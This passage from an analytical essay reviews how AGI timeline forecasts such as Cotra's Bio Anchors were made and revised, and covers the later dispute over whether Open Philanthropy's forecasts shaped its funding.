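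#### Does correcting the growth rates give 2030?

Alexander reports that putting the observed growth rates into Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030, and concludes that one badly wrong parameter ruined an otherwise good forecast. The calculation in *Takeoff Speeds Update* supports this only in part. Faster growth in compute and algorithms moved the model's date for AI that could automate the whole economy from about 2040 to late 2034.

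To get to about 2030, the post also reduced the effective compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, a 5,000-fold cut. The new figure is based on a guess that the best models of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson had estimated that going from 1% to 100% takes about a million times more effective compute, so a model already at 2.5% would need somewhat less than a million times more. The post calls this the more debatable of its two changes and says the true share could be as low as 0.25% or as high as 15%.

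The original 10³⁶ lies between Cotra's medium-horizon and long-horizon anchors. If the lower figure is right, she assumed growth rates that were too low and also put most of her probability on compute requirements that were too high. Nobody will know how much compute advanced AI needs until someone builds it, so it is too early to say that the brain comparisons worked.

### Why the estimate of algorithmic progress was low

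Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI. They trained image-recognition networks designed from 2012 to 2019 until each was as accurate as AlexNet, the best network of 2012. The 2019 network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months, which is a 68% gain in efficiency each year.

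Cotra then assumed slower progress than this, with a halving time of two to three years, for reasons that seemed sensible. Image recognition has a clear test, so many researchers could work directly on improving the score. Nobody could do that for a transformative model, because none existed. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. A 2013 study of six other areas also suggested slower progress, with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

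Her adjustment explains just under a third of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale, and most of the error came from using image classifiers at all. Even if she had kept the 16-month halving time and changed nothing else, closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude would have taken about 24 years.

Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Researchers had already found most of the ways to do it with little computing power, but the largest and most capable systems could still improve a lot. He cites later research in which the measured rate of progress varies tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Some new methods also help only at large scale. *Takeoff Speeds Update* gives the example of the transformer, which outperforms older designs in today's large models but does worse in small ones. A study that measures progress at a fixed 2012 level of performance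 would not capture most of the benefit of such a method.

In 2021, Yudkowsky questioned the estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed only every two to three years. If that were right, he argued, methods from before the transformer should match GPT-2 with about twice the compute, and methods from 2006 should play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute. He found this hard to believe because in 2006 researchers were only beginning to work out how to train networks with many layers. Nobody seems to have run either experiment, but the later measurements suggest he was right to doubt the estimate.

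The new estimate of 200% a year is also uncertain. Some improvements help one family of models but not the next, so measurements that include them may exaggerate progress. And better algorithms may not multiply compute by a fixed amount.

A commenter on Alexander's article offered a less charitable explanation. The commenter suspected that social pressure had largely determined the conclusion, and that if Cotra had used a higher figure for algorithms, she would have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. Alexander replied that she had almost no freedom to choose, since only one suitable study existed. The commenter pointed out that Cotra later moved her own median earlier by changing several other parts of the model. This shows that she had other choices, but it is not evidence about her motives in 2020.

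### Yudkowsky's objection to starting from the brain

Yudkowsky thought Cotra had repeated Moravec's mistake. In his view, the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of that knowledge. Forecasters can plot the growth of computing power but have no good way to plot the other two. From biology, they can learn only how much computing power evolution needed, and evolution works very differently from engineering. He compared the method to noting that a brain uses 20 watts and predicting AGI for the year when a computer can use 20 watts.

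He also argued that such estimates are predictably too high. People do not forget how to build things, so the cost of the cheapest known way to make a mind can only fall. By 2050, researchers would have had three decades to find a better way than training a brain-sized network with 2020 methods. He was struck that the report's median was 30 years away, because forecasters have long joked that strong AI is always 30 years away.

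Cotra had included algorithmic progress, but Yudkowsky answered that researchers would take a different route from the one she imagined, rather than follow hers more efficiently. Alexander thinks the evidence since then mostly favours Cotra on this point, because AI has improved through more compute and steady gains in efficiency, with no change of approach large enough to make her measurements useless. But he gives Yudkowsky credit for the overall direction. Yudkowsky had argued that AGI would come before 2050 either because deep learning succeeded early or because something replaced it, and the first now looks likely.

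A critic replying to Alexander in February 2026 argued that he had been too lenient with Cotra. A chain of rough guesses can give a useful answer if each is off by a factor of two, since five such errors usually multiply to a factor of about five. But one wildly wrong guess ruins the result. The critic saw the evolution anchor, which depends almost entirely on nematodes, as a sign that the method no longer reflected reality. Alexander had argued that the extreme anchors cancel out and that removing them barely changes the date, but the critic saw this as no reason to trust the middle anchors, which came from the same way of thinking.

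The critic also thought a change of approach *had* happened. From about 2024, companies made models much better at hard problems by letting them reason for longer before answering. GPT-5 used perhaps ten times as much training compute as GPT-4 at most, while earlier steps in the series had each used about a hundred times more than the last, and AI still improved quickly. Alexander considers this change real but too small to explain an error of this size. A commenter on the reply took a similar view, saying that longer reasoning had provided about two years of progress almost for free, but that it soon costs more than hiring people.

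The critic is right that cancelling errors are not a reason for confidence. But the clearest error in Bio Anchors is its estimate of algorithmic progress, which has nothing to do with nematodes or brains. A forecaster who knew exactly how much compute was required would still have predicted a date that was much too late if they had used Cotra's growth rates.

A reader named David Schneider-Joseph found a problem with the starting year the model uses for algorithmic progress. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Cotra estimated that AI algorithms were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons have little to do with the algorithms of 2020, and would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. But the model treats the result as the requirement in 2020 and only reduces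 it for progress after that. If the estimate had applied to 2000, 20 years of progress at 30% a year would have cut the requirement about 190-fold by 2020. That alone would bring the date forward by nearly six years.

### A complicated model that depends on a few numbers

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Bio Anchors was an elaborate way of assuming that computing would keep getting cheaper. If it does, some developer will eventually be able to afford even the amount of computing the evolution anchor calls for, so the biological details matter less than they seem to. Alexander never found this convincing, because every forecast has background assumptions and calculating a date from them is still useful. AGI also now seems likely to arrive before computing stops getting cheaper.

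Nostalgebraist's more general point has held up better. He noticed that the result depended heavily on a few inputs that Cotra had estimated roughly. In passing, he gave the example of algorithmic progress, which she had estimated from one paper about image classifiers. Alexander agrees that her estimate of algorithmic progress turned out to be the crucial number.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, concluded that Cotra's model was probably overconfident because it used a wide range for the compute required but single values for quantities such as the halving time of computing prices. He also correctly expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra had assumed, although he had two more years of data.

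Treating the growth rates as uncertain would mainly have raised Cotra's probabilities for early dates, which now look too low. At the observed growth rates, the requirements to which she gave about 45% of her probability could be met by 2030. If she had given growth that fast a one-in-five chance and otherwise kept her original 8%, her probability for 2030 would have been about 15% by a rough calculation (0.2 × 45% + 0.8 × 8%). Her median would have moved much less.

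### Karnofsky's defence

In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Karnofsky called Bio Anchors the forecast he found most informative, but warned that it needed many uncertain assumptions. He later defended it at greater length, while accepting most of the criticisms he had heard. He thought narrow systems would more likely spread through the economy, attract money and data, and gradually become more general, and he did not expect anyone to build transformative AI through a single enormous training run. He thought Bio Anchors helped to set bounds on reasonable forecasts but did not identify the most likely year.

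On Cotra's assumptions, developers could afford training runs by 2060 that were about as large as anyone could imagine needing, including runs for models ten times the size of a brain. Karnofsky therefore said he would be at least mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by that year. By 2100, developers could afford as many computations as all the animals in history performed. This part of his argument has held up well, because faster growth in effective compute means developers could afford those training runs sooner.

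But Karnofsky also used the report to argue against very early dates. He found it hard to see how anyone could give more than a 50% chance by 2036, partly because there would probably not be enough compute by then if long-horizon training turned out to be necessary. At the observed growth rates, there would be enough compute for the long-horizon anchor in about 2033. Even if growth slows somewhat after 2030, a shortage of compute is no longer a good reason to dismiss such forecasts. Karnofsky also argued that 15 years might be too short to assemble the right data and training environments for the hardest tasks, and faster growth in compute doesn't affect that argument.

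## Who changed their dates after GPT-3, by how much, and why?

In 2021 Karnofsky wrote that he would have trouble understanding anyone who gave transformative AI more than a 50% chance by 2036. In December 2025, replying in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he put the chance above 50% by 2036, and even by about 2031. His median had moved almost 30 years earlier. A consistent forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance should later raise it to 50% at most one time in five.

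Most people who gave dates both before and after GPT-3 moved the same way. The table compares people only with themselves, and only where the event stayed the same or very nearly so. (Both of Ege Erdil's forecasts came after GPT-3, but he started with the latest date of anyone here.)

| Forecaster | Event | Earlier forecast | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Irpan | AI matches people at 95% or more of economically valuable work | 2015: 10% by 2045, 50% by 2050 | January 2024: 10% by 2028, 50% by 2045 |
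| Holden Karnofsky | Transformative AI | November 2021: at least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 | December 2025: over 50% by about 2031 |
| Ajeya Cotra | Transformative AI | 2020: 50% by about 2050 | 2022: 50% by 2040 |
| Eli Lifland | Transformative AI | 2021: 50% by about 2060 | July 2022: 50% by about 2050 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Early 2020: 50% by about 2050 (inferred) | January 2026: 50% by December 2030 |
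| Ege Erdil | AI can do almost all fully remote jobs | November 2023: 50% by about 2063 | By March 2026: 50% by 2045 |

Christiano, Shah and Yudkowsky are missing because they have since forecast a different event or given no new figure.

### Irpan's early date moved and his median stayed

Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher who works on robots, is the easiest forecaster to follow because he kept one definition of AGI throughout. In 2015 he thought there was a 10% chance of AGI by 2045. He moved that date to 2035 in August 2020 and to 2028 in January 2024. His median moved from 2050 to 2045 in 2020 and did not change in 2024. His 90% date was 2070 every time. He published the 2015 figures only in 2020.

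Irpan considered two theories. Either larger models would solve most of the remaining problems, or the gains from scaling would run out and researchers would need ideas far from current methods, which would take a long time to find. He showed which way he leaned by guessing how much of AI's progress comes from compute, with the rest coming from better ideas. His guess for compute was 50% in 2015, 65% in 2020 and 80% in 2024. He called the split a "horrid simplification", because new ideas make better use of hardware and more hardware lets researchers try more ideas.

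More faith in scaling would normally bring the median forward too, but Irpan kept his at 2045 because he thought AGI would take a while if scaling stopped. In 2020 he gave AGI a 10% chance by 2035 and a 50% chance by 2045. Those figures imply a 44% chance (40/90) of AGI by 2045 if it hasn't arrived by 2035. In 2024 he raised the 2035 figure to 25%, which moved 15 percentage points from 2035–2045 to the years before 2035 and lowered that 44% chance to 33% (25/75).

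He also admitted a mistake. In 2020 he had written that GPT-3 only predicted words, and that giving it anything like intent would be much harder than it sounded. Developers later got something close enough by using the same prediction method to train a model on examples of instructions and good responses. A model trained this way could outperform an untuned one more than a hundred times its size. Irpan had been right that something important was happening at scale, but he had overestimated how many new ideas were needed to make use of it.

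### GPT-3 and lower estimates of the compute required

Daniel Kokotajlo made the largest early change to his forecast. He later worked at OpenAI and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reconstructs his dates year by year. He put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 30% in 2018 and 40% in early 2020, which the project interprets as medians of about 2070 and 2050. By November 2020 he gave a 50% chance that the "point of no return" would come by 2030.

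The first two medians are uncertain. If Kokotajlo assumed a constant chance each year, his figures would imply medians of about 2061 and 2047, a move of 14 years instead of 20. The point of no return could also come before AGI. But in August 2021 he gave 2029 as his median for AGI, so the jump in 2020 was real, though its exact size is unclear.

GPT-3 and Cotra's draft of Bio Anchors both came out in 2020. Kokotajlo went through her spreadsheet, changed the parameters he disagreed with and got a median of about 2030. He explained his main disagreement in *AI Timelines*, a written discussion with Cotra and Erdil published in November 2023. Cotra had thought that AI would probably need long stretches of experience to learn long tasks. Kokotajlo thought that developers could do most of the training on very short tasks and add a small amount on long ones.

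He gave the example of 100 trillion predictions of what happens next, followed by 100 million tasks of a million seconds each (about 12 days). If each prediction covers one second of experience, the long tasks add another 100 trillion seconds, which only doubles the total. Making all 100 trillion predictions a million seconds long would multiply the original total by a million.

Cotra came to agree with much of this. In 2022 she moved her median ten years earlier, to 2040. She later said her biggest adjustment was to treat language models "plus tinkering" as the default route to transformative AI, rather than one possibility among several. Kokotajlo had thought her biggest adjustment was to allow for AI speeding up AI research before transformative AI arrived, as in Davidson's model. Part of the ten-year change came from Cotra somewhat lowering her threshold for transformative AI. In 2020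 she had pictured AI that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, but by 2022 she thought automating most machine-learning research would be enough.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later joined Kokotajlo at the AI Futures Project, started from roughly Karnofsky's 2021 figures. He had been giving early dates less weight because he thought people who choose to work on AI safety probably lean towards them. In July 2022, after badly underestimating progress on the MATH and MMLU tests, he raised his probability of advanced AI by 2036 from just over 10% to about 20% and moved his median from 2060 to 2050.

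Hardly anyone gave faster algorithmic progress as a reason for changing their dates, although it was the main reason Bio Anchors' dates were too late. Irpan considered the best-known advance of the period, a 2022 finding that smaller models trained on more text make better use of the same compute. He guessed that it had improved efficiency only slightly and did not change his dates. Perhaps people noticed that models were improving and attributed this to scale. Laboratories had also stopped publishing much of what they knew about efficiency, as Irpan pointed out, so outsiders couldn't easily separate the effects of better algorithms from those of scale.

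### ChatGPT and the money that followed

In 2020 Irpan had tried an exercise he called "trying hard to say no". He assumed AGI would come soon, wrote the most plausible story of how it happened, and then asked whether he could refute it. In his story, someone uses a model at least as large as GPT-3 to build an app so useful that customers pay for it. The revenue funds larger models, and researchers converge on the few methods that improve with scale. He decided the story required too many things to go right.

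ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by January 2024 Irpan thought everything he had considered unlikely had come true. When he repeated the exercise, he judged a shortage of data to be the most likely obstacle, because companies were already training on nearly everything on the internet. His earlier dates depend heavily on models learning to generate their own good training data.

The average forecast on the website Metaculus changed even more than Irpan's. *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay by Toby Ord for Forethought, reports that it went from about 50 years until AGI to about five, within a five-year period. The group of forecasters changed over that time, so the average doesn't show how much any one person revised their forecast.

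Cotra said in 2023 that she had naively pictured the kind of language-model products available that year, such as ChatGPT, arriving in 2021. She took the delay as a sign that turning an ability into a useful product is slow, fiddly work. Kokotajlo agreed that he had been wrong about this. He had assumed that at least one laboratory would enthusiastically pursue the fastest route to AGI. He thought the mistake made a difference of only a few years. His median moved to 2027 in December 2022 and stayed there until early 2025.

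Lifland had moved his date to 2038 by January 2024. He no longer remembers exactly why, but thinks GPT-4 and a delayed reaction to Cotra's 2022 update probably contributed. He moved it to 2035 in mid-2024, at least partly because he was spending a lot of time around people who expected AGI soon. Few forecasters admit to this kind of influence, and the influence is a good reason not to count each revision as separate evidence.

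### Reasoning models, and the later dates of 2025

In late 2024 OpenAI introduced models trained to reason at length before they answer. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of a podcast, Rob Wiblin says forecasters then moved their dates sharply earlier, and moved them later again as the models' limitations became clear.

Lifland's dates fit this pattern. In December 2024 he moved his median for AGI earlier, to 2032, after AI did better than he expected on a test of research engineering. He moved it to 2031 the following April. He then moved it later, to 2033 in July 2025 and 2035 in November, after he corrected errors in his forecasting model and a study found that AI tools made some experienced programmers slower.

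Every change Kokotajlo made to his median in this period moved it later. He went from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gap between an AI that had mastered the existing benchmarks and one that could really replace programmers. He suspected that slowing gains from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text, had also influenced him. His median was the end of 2029 by August 2025 and December 2030 by January 2026.

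Around the same time, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back a prediction for 2027. The AI Futures Project replied that most of them had taken the later date from its new forecasting model, which used Lifland's estimates by default, and had wrongly presented it as Kokotajlo's view. They had also compared that date with 2027, which was roughly the most likely year in the project's earlier forecasts. A forecaster's most likely year can be well before her median if she spreads a lot of probability over many later years. Kokotajlo had changed his median by about three years since 2024, a modest revision given that he had never been confident of any particular year.

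Dario Amodei may have become more cautious too. According to Ord's essay, he said in early 2025 that AI comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly arrive by 2030. A year later he told Patel he was 90% confident that it would arrive within ten years.

### AI agents that do research

Forecast dates moved earlier again in 2026. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* considers the surge in AI companies' revenue, METR's chart of task lengths, a breakthrough in mathematics and the first signs of AI helping to build itself. It also discusses AI's continuing trouble running a business and four reasons AGI could still be far off.

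In April the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The project had added results from new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, and switched to a newer version of METR's measurements.

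But nobody knows what length of task an automated coder would have to manage. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore added another method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, based on how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. With Kokotajlo's estimates, a simple version goes like this:

1. AI makes the programmers twice as fast, so the gain over working without AI is 1.
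2. An automated coder would make coding about 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings.
3. If the gain doubles every five months, this takes 21 months and ends in May 2028.

The answer depends heavily on the starting speed-up. Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at four times, and the company's surveys suggest a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which gives a date of late spring 2027. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for the speed-up, from a METR study, is 1.04 times, and with a doubling time of five months that gives spring 2030. The dates are only three years apart, despite such different inputs, because the gain grows exponentially.

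Lifland and colleagues also compared events with the *AI 2027* scenario and found that AI was progressing 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. They said their future forecasts would assume that everyone develops AI as fast as is technically possible, with no deliberate slowdown by governments. This assumption makes the forecast dates earlier. Some members of the group had not previously made it, so their later forecasts are not strictly comparable with their earlier ones.

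The largest revisions followed METR's November report on the acceleration of research at Anthropic. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people rethinking their dates in response, including Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. It also discusses many sceptics. Kokotajlo gave his newest figures in a conversation with Erdil, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, and more than 50% likely that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. In January he gave a 50% chance of a similar level of AI by the end of 2030.

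#### Cotra's latest forecast

Cotra has not published a recent median for transformative AI. In the 2023 discussion, her median for AI that could replace 99% of remote jobs was 13 years away, or about 2036. In January 2026 she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of the year, meaning that firing every researcher and engineer at a company would slow its progress by only 25%. Some forecasters told her that 10% was a bit high, including some who generally expected AGI sooner than she did.

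In March, Cotra wrote that 10% felt about right again and that full automation was much more likely within three to five years. She had predicted in January that the best models would end the year with a 50% time horizon of 24 hours, but Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks. She raised her year-end guess to more than 100 hours. (METR's November figure of about a working week lies between her two guesses, but it comes from a different set of tasks.) Her biggest worry was that she could no longer rule out near-term automation by extrapolating a solid trend.

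#### Christiano's one-in-three chance

Christiano's dates seem to have barely changed for years and then moved very suddenly. In 2018 he gave about a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete by 2028, and 35% by 2038. In a 2023 interview with Patel he gave a 15% chance that AI could build a Dyson sphere, a vast structure to capture a star's energy, by 2030, and 40% by 2040. That autumn, Cotra said his dates had been close to hers in 2020 but were now perhaps a bit later. She thought he gave more weight than she did to the idea that things are "just hard and annoying and take a long time".

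In November 2026 Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year, assuming nobody slows down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). His 2018 figures for AI that could replace every worker implied an average chance of about 1.6% a year up to 2028, so the new figure is about twenty times higher. Part of the difference may come from what he was forecasting, since an AI could perhaps seize power without being able to replace every worker, and the 2018 forecast didn't assume that companies would go as fast as they could. But the difference is so large that he must mostly have changed his mind.

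### Shah and Yudkowsky decline to give dates

Shah has not replaced his 2019 estimate of about 50% by 2039. In the 2025 discussion he said that, if forced to give an opinion, he would rely most on the line of work that began with Bio Anchors and on METR's time horizons. He thought the original Bio Anchors dates were too late mainly because the report ignored the help that AI would give to AI research. That would imply a date earlier than the report's 2050, but not necessarily earlier than his own 2039.

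Yudkowsky did not give a date either. He told Cotra only that her dates were too late. Another participant estimated Yudkowsky's median as between 2028 and 2030, based on two of his half-joking statements. One was his 2017 even-odds bet with Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. The other was a December 2022 tweet, which suggested that a child conceived that month might have a fair chance of living to see kindergarten.

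If that is right, Yudkowsky hardly changed his forecast between 2017 and 2022. But MIRI's researchers collectively thought in 2017 that AGI would quite possibly not arrive by 2035, so either he disagreed with most of his colleagues or the bet was not a serious forecast. He said at the time that it wasn't very serious, so it is weak evidence of how much his forecast changed.

### People who barely moved, and people who still expect the 2040s

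In 2011, Shane Legg of DeepMind gave a mean date of 2028 for human-level AI, and in October 2023 he told Patel that he still saw a 50% chance by 2028. His date was decades earlier than the medians Karnofsky and Cotra first published, but by 2025 Karnofsky's date was within about three years of his. Legg's consistency is impressive, but other people's agreement is much weaker evidence for his date than the arrival of AGI would be.

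Ege Erdil, who was at Epoch AI in 2023 and now works at Google DeepMind, started with a very late forecast and has since moved it much earlier. In the 2023 discussion, his median for AI that could do 99% of remote jobs was 40 years away, compared with 13 for Cotra and four for Kokotajlo. He gave a 50% chance that compute-based models such as Davidson's captured most of what mattered, and said he would agree with Cotra if he were sure they did. If they didn't, he saw no clear path to AGI and expected it to take much longer. He was also wary of any argument with a very dramatic conclusion, because he did not trust himself to judge such arguments.

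By November 2026, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. He and Kokotajlo now disagree mainly about whether AI can keep accelerating AI research when the supply of chips and data is roughly fixed. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance of happening within three years, and doesn't think the evidence justifies a higher estimate. For 2027, he expects AI that can beat any video game sold on the online store Steam and robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed.

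The gap between the two men's forecasts has shrunk from 36 years to little more than a decade, mostly because Erdil changed his. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has medians near 2050, which is still later than either man's forecast.

### Which part of the forecasts moved most

Karnofsky's median date moved by almost 30 years and Kokotajlo's by about 20, but probabilities of advanced AI rose proportionally more for early dates than for later ones. Between 2020 and 2024, Irpan raised his probability of advanced AI by 2035 from 10% to 25% but did not change his probability for 2045. Between 2020 and 2022, Cotra nearly doubled her probability for 2030, from 8% to 15%, and raised her probability for 2050 by only about a quarter, from 47% to 60%.

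The late end of the forecasts moved least. Irpan's 90% date never changed, and in early 2026 Kokotajlo still gave a 10% chance that AI as good as the top experts would arrive after about 2050. These forecasters had come to think AGI might be very close, but they had not much lowered their odds that it was far away.

Ord thinks everyone's forecast should look like this. He argues that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of years. A forecaster who is sure of 2028 must believe that equally capable people with other dates are almost certainly wrong, even though they should turn out to be closer to the truth about half the time. Ord adds that individual experts' forecasts are also wide. In early 2026, Kokotajlo considered 2028 the most likely year, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His forecast implied a 28% chance during the current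 US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later.

In July 2026 Ord told Wiblin that he was keeping his median forecast of 2038. He said that AI has mastered one benchmark after another, but nobody knows whether one more layer of ability remains or ten. He also said that companies can't keep increasing compute at the same rate by spending more and taking chips from other uses. The biggest recent gains, he added, came in mathematics and programming, where a model can attempt a problem many times and check each answer, whereas an AI learning to run a café this way would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones.

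Ord's argument is weakest in assuming that the experts who disagree deserve similar weight. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, by a little. On this evidence, the people with the latest dates should get less weight than the rest. Ord could answer that they were wrong about how fast AI would improve, which is a separate question from how far it has to go. Both points seem right, and together they favour a forecast that is still wide but has an earlier median than an equal mixture of the experts' forecasts would give.

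People who accept the same wide range of dates can still disagree about how to prepare. Ord wants governments to prepare for advanced AI arriving next year, while other people take on work that needs a decade, such as founding a field or negotiating a treaty. One reply to *Broad Timelines* on LessWrong accepts his range but argues that most people should still concentrate on the early dates.

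## Did Open Philanthropy or its critics have the better record?

On 20 December 2025 Yudkowsky posted an accusation against Open Philanthropy and asked people who knew the organisation to refute it. He had been making the accusation in private and felt guilty that its targets had had no chance to answer. In much of the argument that followed, people talked past each other, because the accuracy of Open Philanthropy's forecast dates doesn't settle whether it made good decisions or whether its critics had a better method.

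### The charge

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky said that Open Philanthropy expected AGI in 30 years or more and put the chance of AI ruining the world at 10% or less. He said the same of effective altruism, the movement in which Open Philanthropy developed and which tries to work out how to do the most good. In his view, both had reached these beliefs by invalid reasoning, let the beliefs control funding, and promoted them at the expense of saner ones. His main example was Cotra's report. He recalled staff telling him in person that her report, together with Carlsmith's 5% estimate of catastrophe, represented the outlook that would decide MIRI's chances of a grant.

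He set a narrow test for a refutation: someone had to show that, before ChatGPT came out, people who expected advanced AI sooner or rated its risk higher controlled substantial funding, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind such views. Evidence that staff had been free to discuss them wasn't enough.

He also did not accept Karnofsky's estimate of "at least 10%" by 2036 as a defence. He compared the situation to a sinking ship on which one man is shouting for everyone to get to the lifeboats. A second man, in a much more expensive suit, announces that his expert analysis gives a 10% chance of the ship going down as early as next week.

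Whether Karnofsky's figure did harm depends on what its readers already believed. It might have led people who were already preparing for advanced AI to stop, but it might also have worried people who saw no danger. In 2016 most AI researchers and nearly all of the public saw no danger, so the figure probably alarmed more people than it reassured, though nobody measured this.

### What Open Philanthropy and the Oxford group believed

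Shah thought Yudkowsky's two figures were a fair summary of Open Philanthropy in 2020, though they left out a lot of detail. Karnofsky's own median of 2060 was even later.

Open Philanthropy's reports did not all agree with Cotra's. Davidson's base rates implied much later dates, and his model of AI takeoff implied earlier ones. The takeoff model came out two months after ChatGPT, but someone who had done much of the engineering for it said that the basic version existed by December 2021, and that Davidson spent the next year adding features and responding to feedback. This is good evidence that Open Philanthropy didn't hold the model back until early dates were respectable. It still doesn't meet Yudkowsky's test, because outsiders couldn't read the report before ChatGPT.

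Yudkowsky was further off about Oxford. In the EA Forum discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Ord described an exercise he ran in 2017 with well-known staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, excluding Bostrom. Each person drew a curve of the probability of AGI over time without seeing the others'. Their median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079.

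So a year after Karnofsky published his "at least 10%" by 2036, six of the eight thought there was at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2035. This is better evidence than most of the recollections in the dispute, because Ord was reading from the original curves. But he didn't release the figures until 2025, so they did nothing to correct public opinion at the time. Ord's own date was 2034, and by 2026 he had moved it to 2038, although he may have been using a different definition.

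The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, recalled that around 2017 a couple of leading safety researchers began to argue that AGI might be five years away. He thinks they were remarkably right about scaling but clearly wrong about the date. He also recalled that many other people, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff, expected AGI in 10 to 20 years. Yudkowsky had named MacAskill as typical of the Oxford group he had in mind. MacAskill admitted that his own dates had been wrong but said nobody should treat him as representative of the others.

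### Did the late medians control the money?

Buck Shlegeris, formerly of MIRI, appears to have written the most direct reply on funding. His sense was that most of Open Philanthropy's money for AI safety went to work aimed at scenarios in which AI came earlier and posed a higher risk than Yudkowsky described. Many staff believed that AI would come within 30 years. Many also thought they could do more useful work on the case where AI came early, so they concentrated on it even if it wasn't the most likely.

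A funder who thinks advanced AI is probably 40 years away, but sees a 10% chance of its arriving within 15, can spend most of her money preparing for the earlier date without contradicting herself. If AI is 40 years away, she and others will still have decades to act.

Karnofsky's May 2016 post fits this account. He concluded that it was appropriate "to act as though there is at least a 10% chance". He based AI's priority on this early part of his forecast and did not mention a median. So the claim that a late median controlled the funding doesn't match the reasons he gave for making AI a major priority.

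The 2016 post can't show where the money went afterwards, and nobody in the discussion produced a breakdown of grants. Shlegeris acknowledged that he had backed up only some of his claims. Shah made a similar point about technical research, but he had worked at a centre that Open Philanthropy funded, so he was well informed but not neutral. The matter is unresolved by Yudkowsky's strict test, because the man in charge of the funding did have a late median forecast, and nobody named a colleague who had an earlier one and controlled a large budget.

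Yudkowsky was unmoved by all this. He thought that a funder who says AI is probably far off, but pays for some papers just in case, will get papers that do more harm than good. Researchers learn what the funder likes to hear, and those who won't say it don't get hired. He offered two pieces of evidence:

- Open Philanthropy ran a contest for essays that might change its views on AI, and by his account it gave all the prizes to people arguing for later dates or lower risk. This is suggestive, but the contest ended after ChatGPT, outside the period he had set. One participant added that Open Philanthropy had taken the idea over from another funder that collapsed, and wasn't excited by the entries.
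- He suspected that superforecasters had given low probabilities for AI progress because they sensed that Open Philanthropy wanted them to. But in 2022 the superforecasters did not expect a $300 million training run until 2050, while Cotra had publicly predicted a $1 billion run by 2025. If they had been trying to please Open Philanthropy, they would have given much earlier dates. Open Philanthropy also says it didn't fund that tournament.

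Steinhardt gave a better example for Yudkowsky's side when he revealed that Open Philanthropy had paid for his 2021 forecasts, which badly underestimated progress on mathematics. But he said that some very good forecasters he consulted separately were also surprised. The simplest explanation is that nearly everyone underestimated AI in those years, whether or not Open Philanthropy was funding them.

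Open Philanthropy's small grants to MIRI may have had little to do with forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive. One participant had heard that academics dismissed MIRI as cranks and that Open Philanthropy feared for its own credibility. They also recalled a grant report in which Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI between $500,000 and $1.5 million and chose the lowest figure because of the signal it would send. This is partly rumour, but it suggests that Open Philanthropy could have agreed with Yudkowsky's forecast and still limited its support for MIRI.

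### Yudkowsky's own dates

#### The bet with Caplan

The bet that people cite as Yudkowsky's forecast began as a joke about luck. In 2016 he lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, that AlphaGo would not beat Lee Sedol and that Donald Trump would not become president. The economist Bryan Caplan had won every public bet he had made, so Yudkowsky proposed to exploit Caplan's winning streak by getting him to bet that the world would survive.

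Caplan (2017) published the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky. Caplan paid $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control ends the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface then, or if somebody deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world.

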